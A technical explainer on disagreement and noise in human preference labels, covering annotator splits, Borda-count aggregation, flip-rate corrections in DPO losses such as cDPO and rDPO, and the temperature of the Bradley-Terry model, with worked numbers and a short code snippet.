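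Saravanan and colleagues tested this rule only on synthetic data, simulating the three cases with the same vote shares, 512 single votes per pair and a threshold of 0.15 for both quantities. Single votes did little better than chance at choosing the response, and only repeats and a tie option together identified all three cases reliably. Since the simulated judges followed the model's assumptions exactly, the simulation checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about how people behave. The threshold was also chosen for the simulation, so exceeding it with a value of 0.24 is no reason to personalise a model.

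τ would also be high if judges shared the same values but half of them read "helpful" as "informative" and the other half as "reassuring", so a high τ doesn't prove that their values differ. In that case, the project should rewrite its instructions before it tries to represent two points of view.

### Why judges split

Reading the pairs that annotators split on gives some idea of which explanations for disagreement are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each with votes from four annotators, who could declare a tie and say whether their preference was slight or significant. The unfiltered version of HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Its annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

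A pair counts as split if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. Annotators held significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 pairs in each dataset on which judges disagreed. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

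| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

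In a typical case, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors.

The table supports the narrower conclusion that split pairs usually differ in ways on which reasonable people could disagree. Researchers assigned the causes by reading the answers, and their agreement was moderate (κ of 0.58 to 0.59). Each vote on a pair also came from a different annotator, so a vote for the shorter answer could come from someone who always wants short answers or from someone who wavers from day to day. These data therefore don't give a value for τ.

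Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models reflect the splits. They trained Bradley-Terry models, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on either the majority vote for each pair or every individual vote. Training on every vote made the model less confident on MultiPref pairs without dissent. It gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 67%, compared with 79% for the model trained on majority votes.

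The reward models tested were no better than chance at identifying contested pairs. If a model had learned where people disagree, its reward gaps would be smaller on those pairs. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly drawn contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly drawn agreed one, so 0.5 is chance. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 across the two datasets, and two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref.

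The plain loss reproduces the vote share only when each pair has many labels, but here the models had to predict how people would vote on 500 new pairs from the text alone. In practice, a large reward gap is no evidence that judges agreed. Models that predict a range of rewards for each answer did better in the same study, and the researchers' own versions scored 0.58 to 0.65.

Using a language model as the judge also hides disagreement among annotators. With a standard judging prompt, one model picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on, about the same rate as on the pairs they agreed on (73%). When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the model preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When such a model supplies the training labels, a disagreement among people may disappear before training starts.

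### Judgments with no settled preference behind them

Treating a split between judges as a difference in taste assumes that each judge has a settled taste. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, which found that when people were asked some political questions again months later, their answers were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Many respondents had no stable opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. A constructed preference is slightly different, because the person weighs real considerations but forms the judgment on the spot from whichever ones stand out.

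The evidence comes from two datasets of scores. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026), the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues defined inconsistency in two ways. The first flags very similar items that the same person scored at least 15 points apart. This applied to 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). For example, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

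Some of the flagged cases are less clear. In more than half of those from PRISM, the two answers differed, so different scores may have been reasonable. Only 44 of the 136 involved the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers, again by reading the content, judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences.

The second definition is a ratio of variances. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of equally large random samples of all their ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

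That reading is questionable because Li and colleagues generated their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. A careful person who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all near 100. The ratio therefore reflects both instability and fine discrimination, which may partly explain why the half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

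The paper's best-known claim, which rests on this second measure, is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Removing the inconsistent half therefore changed 11% of the labels. The published 18.6% is close to the total for both halves, 28 of 150.

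Even 11% is probably higher than an ordinary dataset would show, because Li and colleagues deliberately favoured borderline prompts. They intended 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can flip a majority. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

They also concede that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better than the other. They add that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They are mainly concerned with ambiguous and value-laden judgments. Both datasets also record scores, and a person's scores can move by 20 points between sessions without changing which of two answers that person would choose. The results are a good reason to include repeated pairs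 in a project, but they don't provide a flip rate for pairwise labels.

### One reward for a mixed population

Even when judges differ in stable ways, a single reward model has to combine their preferences into one score per answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out how the model combines them. The paper uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge followed.

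Fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to data from judges who disagree provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of judges who would choose it over another answer, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward function that can take any values, and pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the answers.

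Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions, whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. In a small version with made-up numbers, six well-off students mildly prefer advice on essays to advice on grants, while four poorer students need the grants badly.

| Answer | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average value | Borda count, essays and grants only | Borda count, all three answers |
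|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Grants | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Loans | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | – | 0.2 |

If the developer compares only essays and grants, six students in ten choose essays. The fitted reward is therefore higher for essays by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, although advice on grants is worth almost three times as much on average. The votes don't measure how much the other four students care about grants. They would be the same if grants were worth 1 to those students instead of 10.

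Adding the answer about loans reverses the ranking. All ten students prefer grants to loans, which raises the Borda count of grants to 0.7. The fitted rewards now put grants ahead of essays by about 0.31 and predict that 58% of students would choose grants over essays, although only 40% would. No student has changed their mind, so the ranking depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

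Judges can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the six well-off students pretended to prefer loans to grants, the Borda count of grants would fall to 0.4 and essays would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

Random inconsistency does less damage. If the hidden influences on each answer are independent and follow the same distribution, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value, under mild conditions. Judges who are merely noisy can satisfy the first requirement, but the students don't, because wealth affects the value of advice on grants far more than the value of advice on essays. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

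In Anthropic's early preference data, for example, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other, but a reward model trained on both halves doesn't receive the criterion as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, each with one safe answer and one harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. A project that records which criterion each judge applied can train a separate reward for each criterion and decide how to weigh them.

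## Label smoothing: how many labels to treat as wrong

A project that has estimated what fraction of its labels are wrong can use that fraction as the flip rate ε in its training loss. Label smoothing is the best-known way to do this, but two other losses take the same ε and have the opposite effect. With ε at 0.2, label smoothing makes the trained model less confident than plain DPO would, while the other two losses make it more confident. Anyone choosing ε therefore needs to know which loss their software uses.

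### Judges who sometimes answer at random

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each choice. The plain Bradley-Terry model implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in reward grows. With the temperature s at 1 and a difference of 10, only one judge in 22,000 would choose the worse clip. People press the wrong key more often than that, so the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

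A random answer is right half the time, so 10% random answers amount to a flip rate of 5%:

0.9 · σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.1 · ½ = 0.95 · σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05 · σ(r₂ − r₁).

Under this assumption, the predicted probability of a choice stays between 5% and 95%. Anyone who copies the 10% into a setting for the flip rate will assume twice as many errors as Christiano and colleagues did.

The paper explains why assuming a minimum error rate makes sense, but it reports no measurement behind the 10%. Its ablation experiments, which removed or changed parts of the method to see what each contributed, did not test this assumption. The contractors could mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, so the 10% did not have to cover ties, as it would have if they had been forced to pick one.

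### What each loss fits

Let u stand for σ(βΔ), the model's probability that a judge who makes no slip would make the recorded choice. The assumption from 2017 then leads to a loss known as the mixture likelihood:

mixture: −log[(1 − ε)u + ε(1 − u)].

Either the judge preferred the answer that the label names, or the judge preferred the other answer and the label was flipped. The loss adds the probabilities of these two cases before taking the logarithm.

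Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed a simpler loss in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO, or cDPO. It applies ordinary label smoothing to DPO:

cDPO: −(1 − ε) log u − ε log(1 − u).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the mixture loss becomes cDPO if you take the logarithm of each term before averaging instead of after. By Jensen's inequality, the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the mixture loss. The bound is loose where the model is confident. With ε at 0.2 and u at 0.99, the mixture loss is 0.23 and the cDPO loss is 0.93.

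Chowdhury and colleagues propose a third loss, robust DPO or rDPO, which subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it:

rDPO: [−(1 − ε) log u + ε log(1 − u)]/(1 − 2ε).

Dividing by 1 − 2ε makes the rDPO loss unbiased. If labels flip at random with probability ε, the rDPO loss averaged over those flips equals the plain DPO loss on the correct label.

The difference is easier to see in another form. Because −log(1 − u) equals −log u + βΔ,

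cDPO = DPO + ε · βΔ,

rDPO = DPO − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] · βΔ.

Smoothing adds a penalty proportional to the gap Δ between the chosen and rejected answers, while rDPO adds a bonus proportional to that gap. With ε at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 per unit of βΔ and the bonus is 0.33.

If judges would choose answer 1 in a pair with probability 0.9 when they made no mistakes, and 20% of labels are flipped, then answer 1 wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded labels. With many labels on this pair, training with each loss converges to the following result.

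- Plain DPO matches the labels and fits 0.74.
- In cDPO, each label for answer 1 contributes 0.8 towards that answer, and each label for answer 2 contributes 0.2. The result is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.
- rDPO subtracts the second term and rescales: (0.74 × 0.8 − 0.26 × 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.
- The mixture predicts the labels correctly when 0.8u + 0.2(1 − u) = 0.74, which also gives a u of 0.9.

| Loss (ε = 0.2) | Fitted probability, for a given share of labels | In the example | Log-ratio gap Δ at β = 0.1 |
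|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | share | 0.74 | 10.5 |
| cDPO | ε + (1 − 2ε) × share | 0.644 | 5.9 |
| rDPO | (share − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.9 | 22.0 |
| Mixture | (share − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 0.9 | 22.0 |

Random flips turn a true preference p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. Smoothing applies the same formula again to labels that the flips have already pulled towards 50%, so it lowers confidence further without undoing the errors. In the trained model, Δ under smoothing is about a quarter of its value under rDPO.

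The correction can also be made after training. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives the model that plain DPO reaches on noisy labels and shows how to recover from it the model that clean labels would have produced. For the example pair, the fitted 0.74 becomes (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

All these values describe where training would end with unlimited labels and steps. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li study a limited number of steps instead, because they consider this closer to how people train language models. A short run may stop well before any loss reaches its fitted value.

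### What smoothing is good for

Smoothing gives training a finite target. On a pair with one label, plain DPO always gains by widening the gap. cDPO stops gaining at

Δ = log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β,

which is 22 when ε and β are both 0.1, and 13.9 when ε is 0.2. This removes the problem that Azar and colleagues found with unanimous samples: the rejected answer keeps some probability, and β again determines how much.

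Whether the finite target is accurate depends on how far the model memorises individual labels. If it memorises them completely, and two judges choose the same answer 72% of the time, a new judge will agree with a memorised label 72% of the time on average. The best single prediction for all such labels is therefore 0.72, which smoothing produces when ε is 0.28. This value is the disagreement rate, 1 − A, not the flip rate of 0.17 that the agreement formula would give.

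Now suppose the model memorises nothing and learns only from patterns shared by many pairs. Opposite labels on similar pairs already keep its predictions near the true vote share, so any smoothing pulls them too low. Real runs fall between these extremes. More passes over the data push a run towards memorisation, and Hugging Face's DPO trainer makes three by default. Smoothing is therefore best understood as protection against trusting single labels too much, and its strength depends on the training run as well as the judges.

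### Setting ε too high or too low

The fitted probabilities of rDPO and the mixture are sensitive to ε. The table uses the same pair, where the true preference is 0.9, the true flip rate is 0.2 and 74% of labels favour answer 1.

| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.692 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.644 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.596 | no finite optimum | approaches 1 |

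With ε at 0.3, the rDPO formula gives a target probability of (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4, or 1.1. No probability can exceed 1, so the loss keeps falling towards minus infinity as the gap widens. The mixture can predict that at most 70% of labels will favour answer 1, so it fits best as u approaches 1. Its gap also has no limit, but its loss levels off at about 0.58, so widening the gap further reduces the loss less and less. Smoothing has a finite optimum at every setting in the table, although a higher ε moves that optimum further from the truth.

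rDPO runs into this problem whenever the share of labels for one answer reaches 1 − ε, which can happen by chance even when ε is correct. With ten labels on the example pair, the share for answer 1 is 80% or more about half the time. With 100 labels, this happens about 10% of the time. With a single label, which is the usual case, it always happens. rDPO therefore depends on similar pairs with opposite labels to hold the gap in check, or on training that stops early. The average over flips is correct, but the loss on any one label has no minimum.

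The flip rate calculated from agreement is too high for rDPO and the mixture. It counts every dissenting vote as an error, but the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for some dissent when two answers are close in quality. On the example pair, two judges agree 61.5% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²), and the agreement formula converts this to an ε of 0.26. With that value, rDPO fits a probability of 1 instead of 0.9.

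For both losses, ε should be the error rate that remains when one answer is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues used this error rate to justify their assumption. Extra labels on pairs with an obvious winner can provide an estimate. On the easy part of the SAGE test suite, for example, graduate students disagreed 14.5% of the time. By the formula, that gives an ε of about 0.08, although the 14.5% includes disagreements about ties.

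Stable differences in taste also inflate estimates of ε. If 80% of judges always prefer answer 1 and 20% always prefer answer 2, no label is flipped. rDPO with ε set to 0.2 would still fit a probability of 1 that answer 1 is preferred, and the minority's preference would disappear from the model. Measuring persistent disagreement before setting ε helps prevent this.

These distinctions may explain why published advice varies so much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rDPO formula and states that an ε between 0.05 and 0.2 covers most real annotation noise. *ROPO* (2024), citing earlier studies, puts noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts that judges will split on ambiguous pairs, so the higher range would be a poor choice of ε for rDPO.

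### Labels that contradict the model

The losses also differ in how strongly a single label changes the model. In each loss, the update from one label is a weight multiplied by a direction that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The table gives the weight for ε = 0.2.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
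| 1% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1%. Either the model is badly wrong or the label is, and with a fifth of all labels flipped, a wrong label is more likely. The mixture accounts for this by applying Bayes' rule. The label raises the probability that judges really prefer the chosen answer from 1% to 3.9%, and the weight is the difference, 0.029. Plain DPO makes nearly its largest possible update on such a label. Smoothing subtracts 0.2 from DPO's weight whatever the model predicts, so it barely discounts this label. It has more effect on labels that the model already fits well, where the weight becomes negative and the update narrows the gap between the two answers.

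rDPO adds 0.33 to every weight, which makes its updates on flipped labels larger than DPO's. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels outnumber flipped ones and also get larger updates, so the model moves faster in the right direction on average. The cancellation needs many labels, and until then the flipped ones do more harm than they would under DPO.

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) study the most extreme case, a flipped label that the model contradicts with near certainty. They prove that its influence does not fall to zero under DPO, cDPO or rDPO. The limit is lower for cDPO than for DPO, and higher for rDPO, as the top row of the table suggests. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's weight by a power of the model's probability for that label, so the influence does fall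 to zero. They don't compare the mixture, whose weight also falls to zero.

Discounting labels that contradict the model can do harm, because those labels are sometimes right. If the model has learned early in training that longer answers are better, the mixture will discount the labels that could correct it. DPO training starts with every Δ at zero, so all labels begin with equal weight, but an early mistake can become hard to reverse. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is reasonable for pairs with a clear winner. But on a pair where 60% of judges prefer one answer, a vote for the other is common and gives little reason to suspect an error.

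Some losses don't need ε. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and the reversed label always add up to the same constant. The loss 1 − u is an example, because (1 − u) + u = 1. Flipping labels at any fixed rate below one half only rescales the average of such a loss and adds a constant, so the minimum doesn't move. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on this property and notes that the method in *ROPO* doesn't require the noise rate because it combines a symmetric loss with the ordinary one.

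The drawback of the loss 1 − u is that it is lowest at a probability of 1 whenever more than half the labels favour an answer. In DPO, it would move the model as far for a 51% majority as for a 99% majority. Other methods estimate the reliability of each label separately. For example, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for every training example.

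### Experiments with rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task where they knew the correct labels. They took the first 20 tokens of film reviews from IMDb and had GPT-2 Large, a small language model, complete each opening four times. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. They dropped pairs of completions whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, kept 10,000 pairs for training and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average reward of reviews written by the trained models, with the standard deviation across reviews.

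| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.93 ± 0.26 | 0.72 ± 0.43 | 0.88 ± 0.32 |
| cDPO | 0.84 ± 0.36 | 0.82 ± 0.37 | 0.83 ± 0.37 |
| rDPO | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |

A mixture of 88% clearly positive reviews and 12% clearly negative ones would produce an average of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.32. rDPO removed nearly all of the negative reviews. Smoothing did worse than no correction, probably because it moved the fitted probabilities further from the true preference. The classifier always prefers the more positive review, so the true preference on these pairs is 1, and the flips reduce it to 0.6. Smoothing with ε at 0.4 lowers the target further, to 0.52, and shrinks the fitted gap to about a fifth of DPO's.

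The experiment suits rDPO unusually well. Every pair has a right answer, the flips are random and equally common on all pairs, and the researchers chose the flip rate themselves. The measure also rewards positive reviews and doesn't penalize moving far from the reference model, so a loss that keeps widening the gap doesn't score worse for it.

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Smoothing helped this time, with an average reward of 0.87 compared with 0.78 for the plain loss. The unbiased loss reached 0.94, and clean labels gave 0.99. They also mention an earlier study in which smoothed reward models did better than plain ones on noisy data. However, a smoothed reward model gives smaller reward differences, so the same KL coefficient holds the language model closer to its starting point unless the software rescales the rewards.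 The gain from smoothing may therefore reflect a stronger KL penalty as well as better rewards.

A second experiment used Anthropic's preference data, where nobody knows the true flip rate. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large with rDPO at four values of ε, from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. They then trained DPO and cDPO on the same data, with smoothing also at 0.1, and repeated the comparison with the larger Llama-2-7B. A language model judged the outputs against the answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen. The table shows the percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model.

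| Loss | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.20 | 45.78 |
| cDPO (ε = 0.1) | 18.34 | 39.16 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 24.32 | 51.20 |

The order is the same for both models, which is some evidence that rDPO helps with real labels, though it is weaker than the evidence from IMDb. The results have no error bars, and rDPO's lead over DPO with GPT-2 Large is only about two points. The researchers also chose ε based on rDPO's accuracy and used the same value for smoothing. The two losses use ε in opposite ways, and tuning it separately for smoothing might have led to a much smaller value.

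The crowdworkers' agreement with Anthropic's researchers suggested an ε of about 0.25 or more, and Fujisawa and colleagues cite estimates that over 25% of the dataset's feedback is inconsistent. The best ε in the experiment was less than half that. One would expect this gap if the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for most errors on close pairs. It is also possible that rDPO becomes harder to train as ε rises, which would favour a low value however reliable the judges were.

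### How many more labels noise requires

Flipped labels make a dataset less informative even when the loss and ε are correct. At a flip rate of 0.2, about 80 of every 100 labels are right and 20 are wrong, and the wrong ones cancel 20 of the right ones. This leaves the signal at 60% of its original strength, a fraction of 1 − 2ε, but does not reduce the random variation. The number of labels needed for a given precision grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so it rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)².

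| Flip rate ε | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues derive this factor by comparing upper bounds on the error of rDPO and of DPO on clean data. Their proof covers models in which training changes only the last layer, and it requires the reference model's answers to vary enough to show the effect of every feature. The factor is therefore a guide to how the number of labels needed grows with the flip rate, not a prediction for a particular run. For a single pair with a true preference of 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, but estimating the preference as precisely as with clean labels takes 5.9 times as many labels.

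By this factor, the 10,000 noisy IMDb labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones. rDPO reached its final score after 200 steps of 16 pairs, the equivalent of 128 clean labels. This suggests that writing positive reviews is easy to learn. Learning a subtler quality might have required far more data at the same flip rate.

In the 2017 Atari experiments, a set of human labels was often about as useful as a set 40% smaller from a synthetic judge that never erred. If flipped labels were the only cause, this gap would correspond to an ε of about 0.11, roughly twice the rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. They also suggest other causes, including inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling.

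The factor can also help a project decide between relabelling old pairs and labelling new ones. With ε at 0.2, a majority vote of three independent judges is wrong 10.4% of the time. Training on these majority labels takes about 1.6 times as many pairs as training on clean data, and each pair needs three labels, so the project needs about 4.8 labels for each label that clean data would require. Labelling new pairs once takes about 2.8. If new pairs are cheap to produce, extra labels are better used on them, apart from the repeated labels needed to estimate ε.

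### What training libraries do with ε

Current libraries default to plain DPO with no label smoothing. Hugging Face calls this loss "sigmoid", and EasyDeL, another training library, has the same defaults. Anyone who keeps these defaults is assuming that ε is zero, so that the Bradley-Terry model accounts for every disagreement.

The setting's effect depends on the library and sometimes on its version. PyTorch's `label_smoothing` applies cDPO. Hugging Face's earlier documentation described the same behaviour for its parameter of the same name and also listed a loss called "robust", which is rDPO. The current documentation describes the parameter only for "robust" and for "exo_pair", an unrelated method that requires a value above 0 and recommends 0.001. With the default loss, `label_smoothing` may therefore have no effect, which users can check in the code of their installed version.

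Hugging Face also gives 0.1 as a typical value for the "robust" loss and attributes it to Chowdhury and colleagues. That value was the best of four on one dataset, so it is a weak default for other judges. On the example pair, 0.1 raises the fitted probability from 0.74 to 0.80 under rDPO and lowers it to 0.69 under cDPO.

Papers also confuse the two losses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. Fujisawa and colleagues print cDPO with a minus sign between its two terms, which makes it a multiple of rDPO. Checking the loss numerically is more reliable than going by its name. With ε at 0.1 and βΔ at 5, the loss on one label should be 0.007 for plain DPO, 0.51 for cDPO, 0.11 for the mixture and −0.62 for rDPO, the only one of the four that can go below zero.

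Hugging Face's list of losses doesn't include the mixture, but the library lets users supply their own. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to do this by overriding a single method of the trainer, and its example already computes Δ. The mixture loss then takes one statement, written here to stay accurate when the model is very confident:

```python
loss = -torch.logaddexp(
    math.log(1 - eps) + F.logsigmoid(beta * delta),
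    math.log(eps) + F.logsigmoid(-beta * delta),
).mean()
```

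## The temperature: how sharply judges tell better from worse

A flip rate represents a judge as equally unreliable on every pair, whether the two answers are nearly equal or one is nonsense. The temperature s instead represents a limited ability to see small differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge labels a pair correctly with probability σ(d/s), where d is the better answer's reward minus the worse answer's.

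Doubling s reduces the odds of a correct label to their square root. If judges label a pair correctly 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling s makes them 3 to 1, so judges are right 75% of the time. A flip rate of 0.1875 would also lower accuracy on that pair to 75%, because 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.75. On other pairs the two changes have different effects.

| Correct labels at first | After doubling s | After adding a flip rate of 0.1875 |
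|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 56% |
| 75% | 63% | 66% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 81% |

A high temperature is hard to tell from a high flip rate on close pairs, but the two can be told apart on clear pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models careless annotators in both ways, either as labeling at random part of the time or as having a high temperature. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulates the second kind of error by adding noise to the rewards before comparing them, so wrong labels fall mainly on pairs with similar rewards.

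Real judges seem to have both weaknesses. The graduate students who labelled the SAGE test suite disagreed more than twice as often on its hard part as on its easy part, which a constant flip rate can't explain. But they also disagreed on some easy comparisons, perhaps because of slips. The model that Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 allows for both.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Multiplying s and every reward by the same factor changes no prediction, so no number of labels can determine s. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in inferring players' payoffs from their moves, and notes that a wrong temperature biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

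A judge's error rate doesn't determine s either, because the error rate also depends on which pairs the judge compares. Sun and colleagues calculate how often a judge is right about two random answers from one model, assuming normally distributed rewards. Judges label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the standard deviation of the reward gap equals s, 78% if it is twice s, and 84% if it is about three times s. (The paper lists these figures against the standard deviation of individual answers' rewards, but they fit that of the gap, which is √2 times as large.) A project can therefore get more reliable labels from the same judges by choosing pairs that differ more in reward.

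The same reasoning gives another way to estimate how often judges err from how often they agree. If two judges agree 72% of the time and the gaps are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the gaps is about 2.3 times s and judges err on about 20% of pairs. That is between the 17% implied by a constant flip rate and the upper limit of 28%. The agreement rate determines only the ratio of the standard deviation to s, so s itself could still have any value.

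Setting s to 1 therefore defines one unit of reward as the difference at which judges pick the better answer 73% of the time. The choice of unit doesn't affect how answers are ranked. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for inferring goals from behaviour, where assuming the wrong temperature still preserves the ordering that the true reward implies.

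The unit of reward matters when a reward is combined with a quantity that has its own unit. That quantity is usually the KL penalty, which is why DPO's β equals λ/s, but it can also be another reward. Suppose one reward model learns helpfulness and another learns safety, both with s set to 1, and judges are twice as noisy about safety as about helpfulness. The safety rewards will be half as large as they should be, so a plain sum gives safety half its intended weight.

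*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward function that a person wrote and learns a correction from comparisons. Suppose the written reward scores one course of action 10 higher than another, but judges choose the other 60% of the time. With s at 1, the corrected gap should be −0.41, so the correction is −10.41. With s at 10, the gap should be −4.05 and the correction −14.05. The paper's loss sets s to 1, which suits its simulated judges because they follow the same formula. For human judges, someone would have to measure s in the units of the written reward.

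### Experts and crowdworkers in one dataset

Pooling labels from groups with different temperatures can make even the ranking wrong. Suppose the temperature s is 1 for experts and 2 for crowdworkers, answer B is 1 worse than answer A, and answer C is 1.5 worse than A. Experts, who compare only A and B, choose A 73% of the time. Crowdworkers, who compare only A and C, choose A just 68% of the time, although the difference is larger. A reward model that assumes an s of 1 for everyone places B 1 below A and C 0.75 below A, so it ranks C above B. The ranking would have been correct if both groups had judged both pairs in equal numbers.

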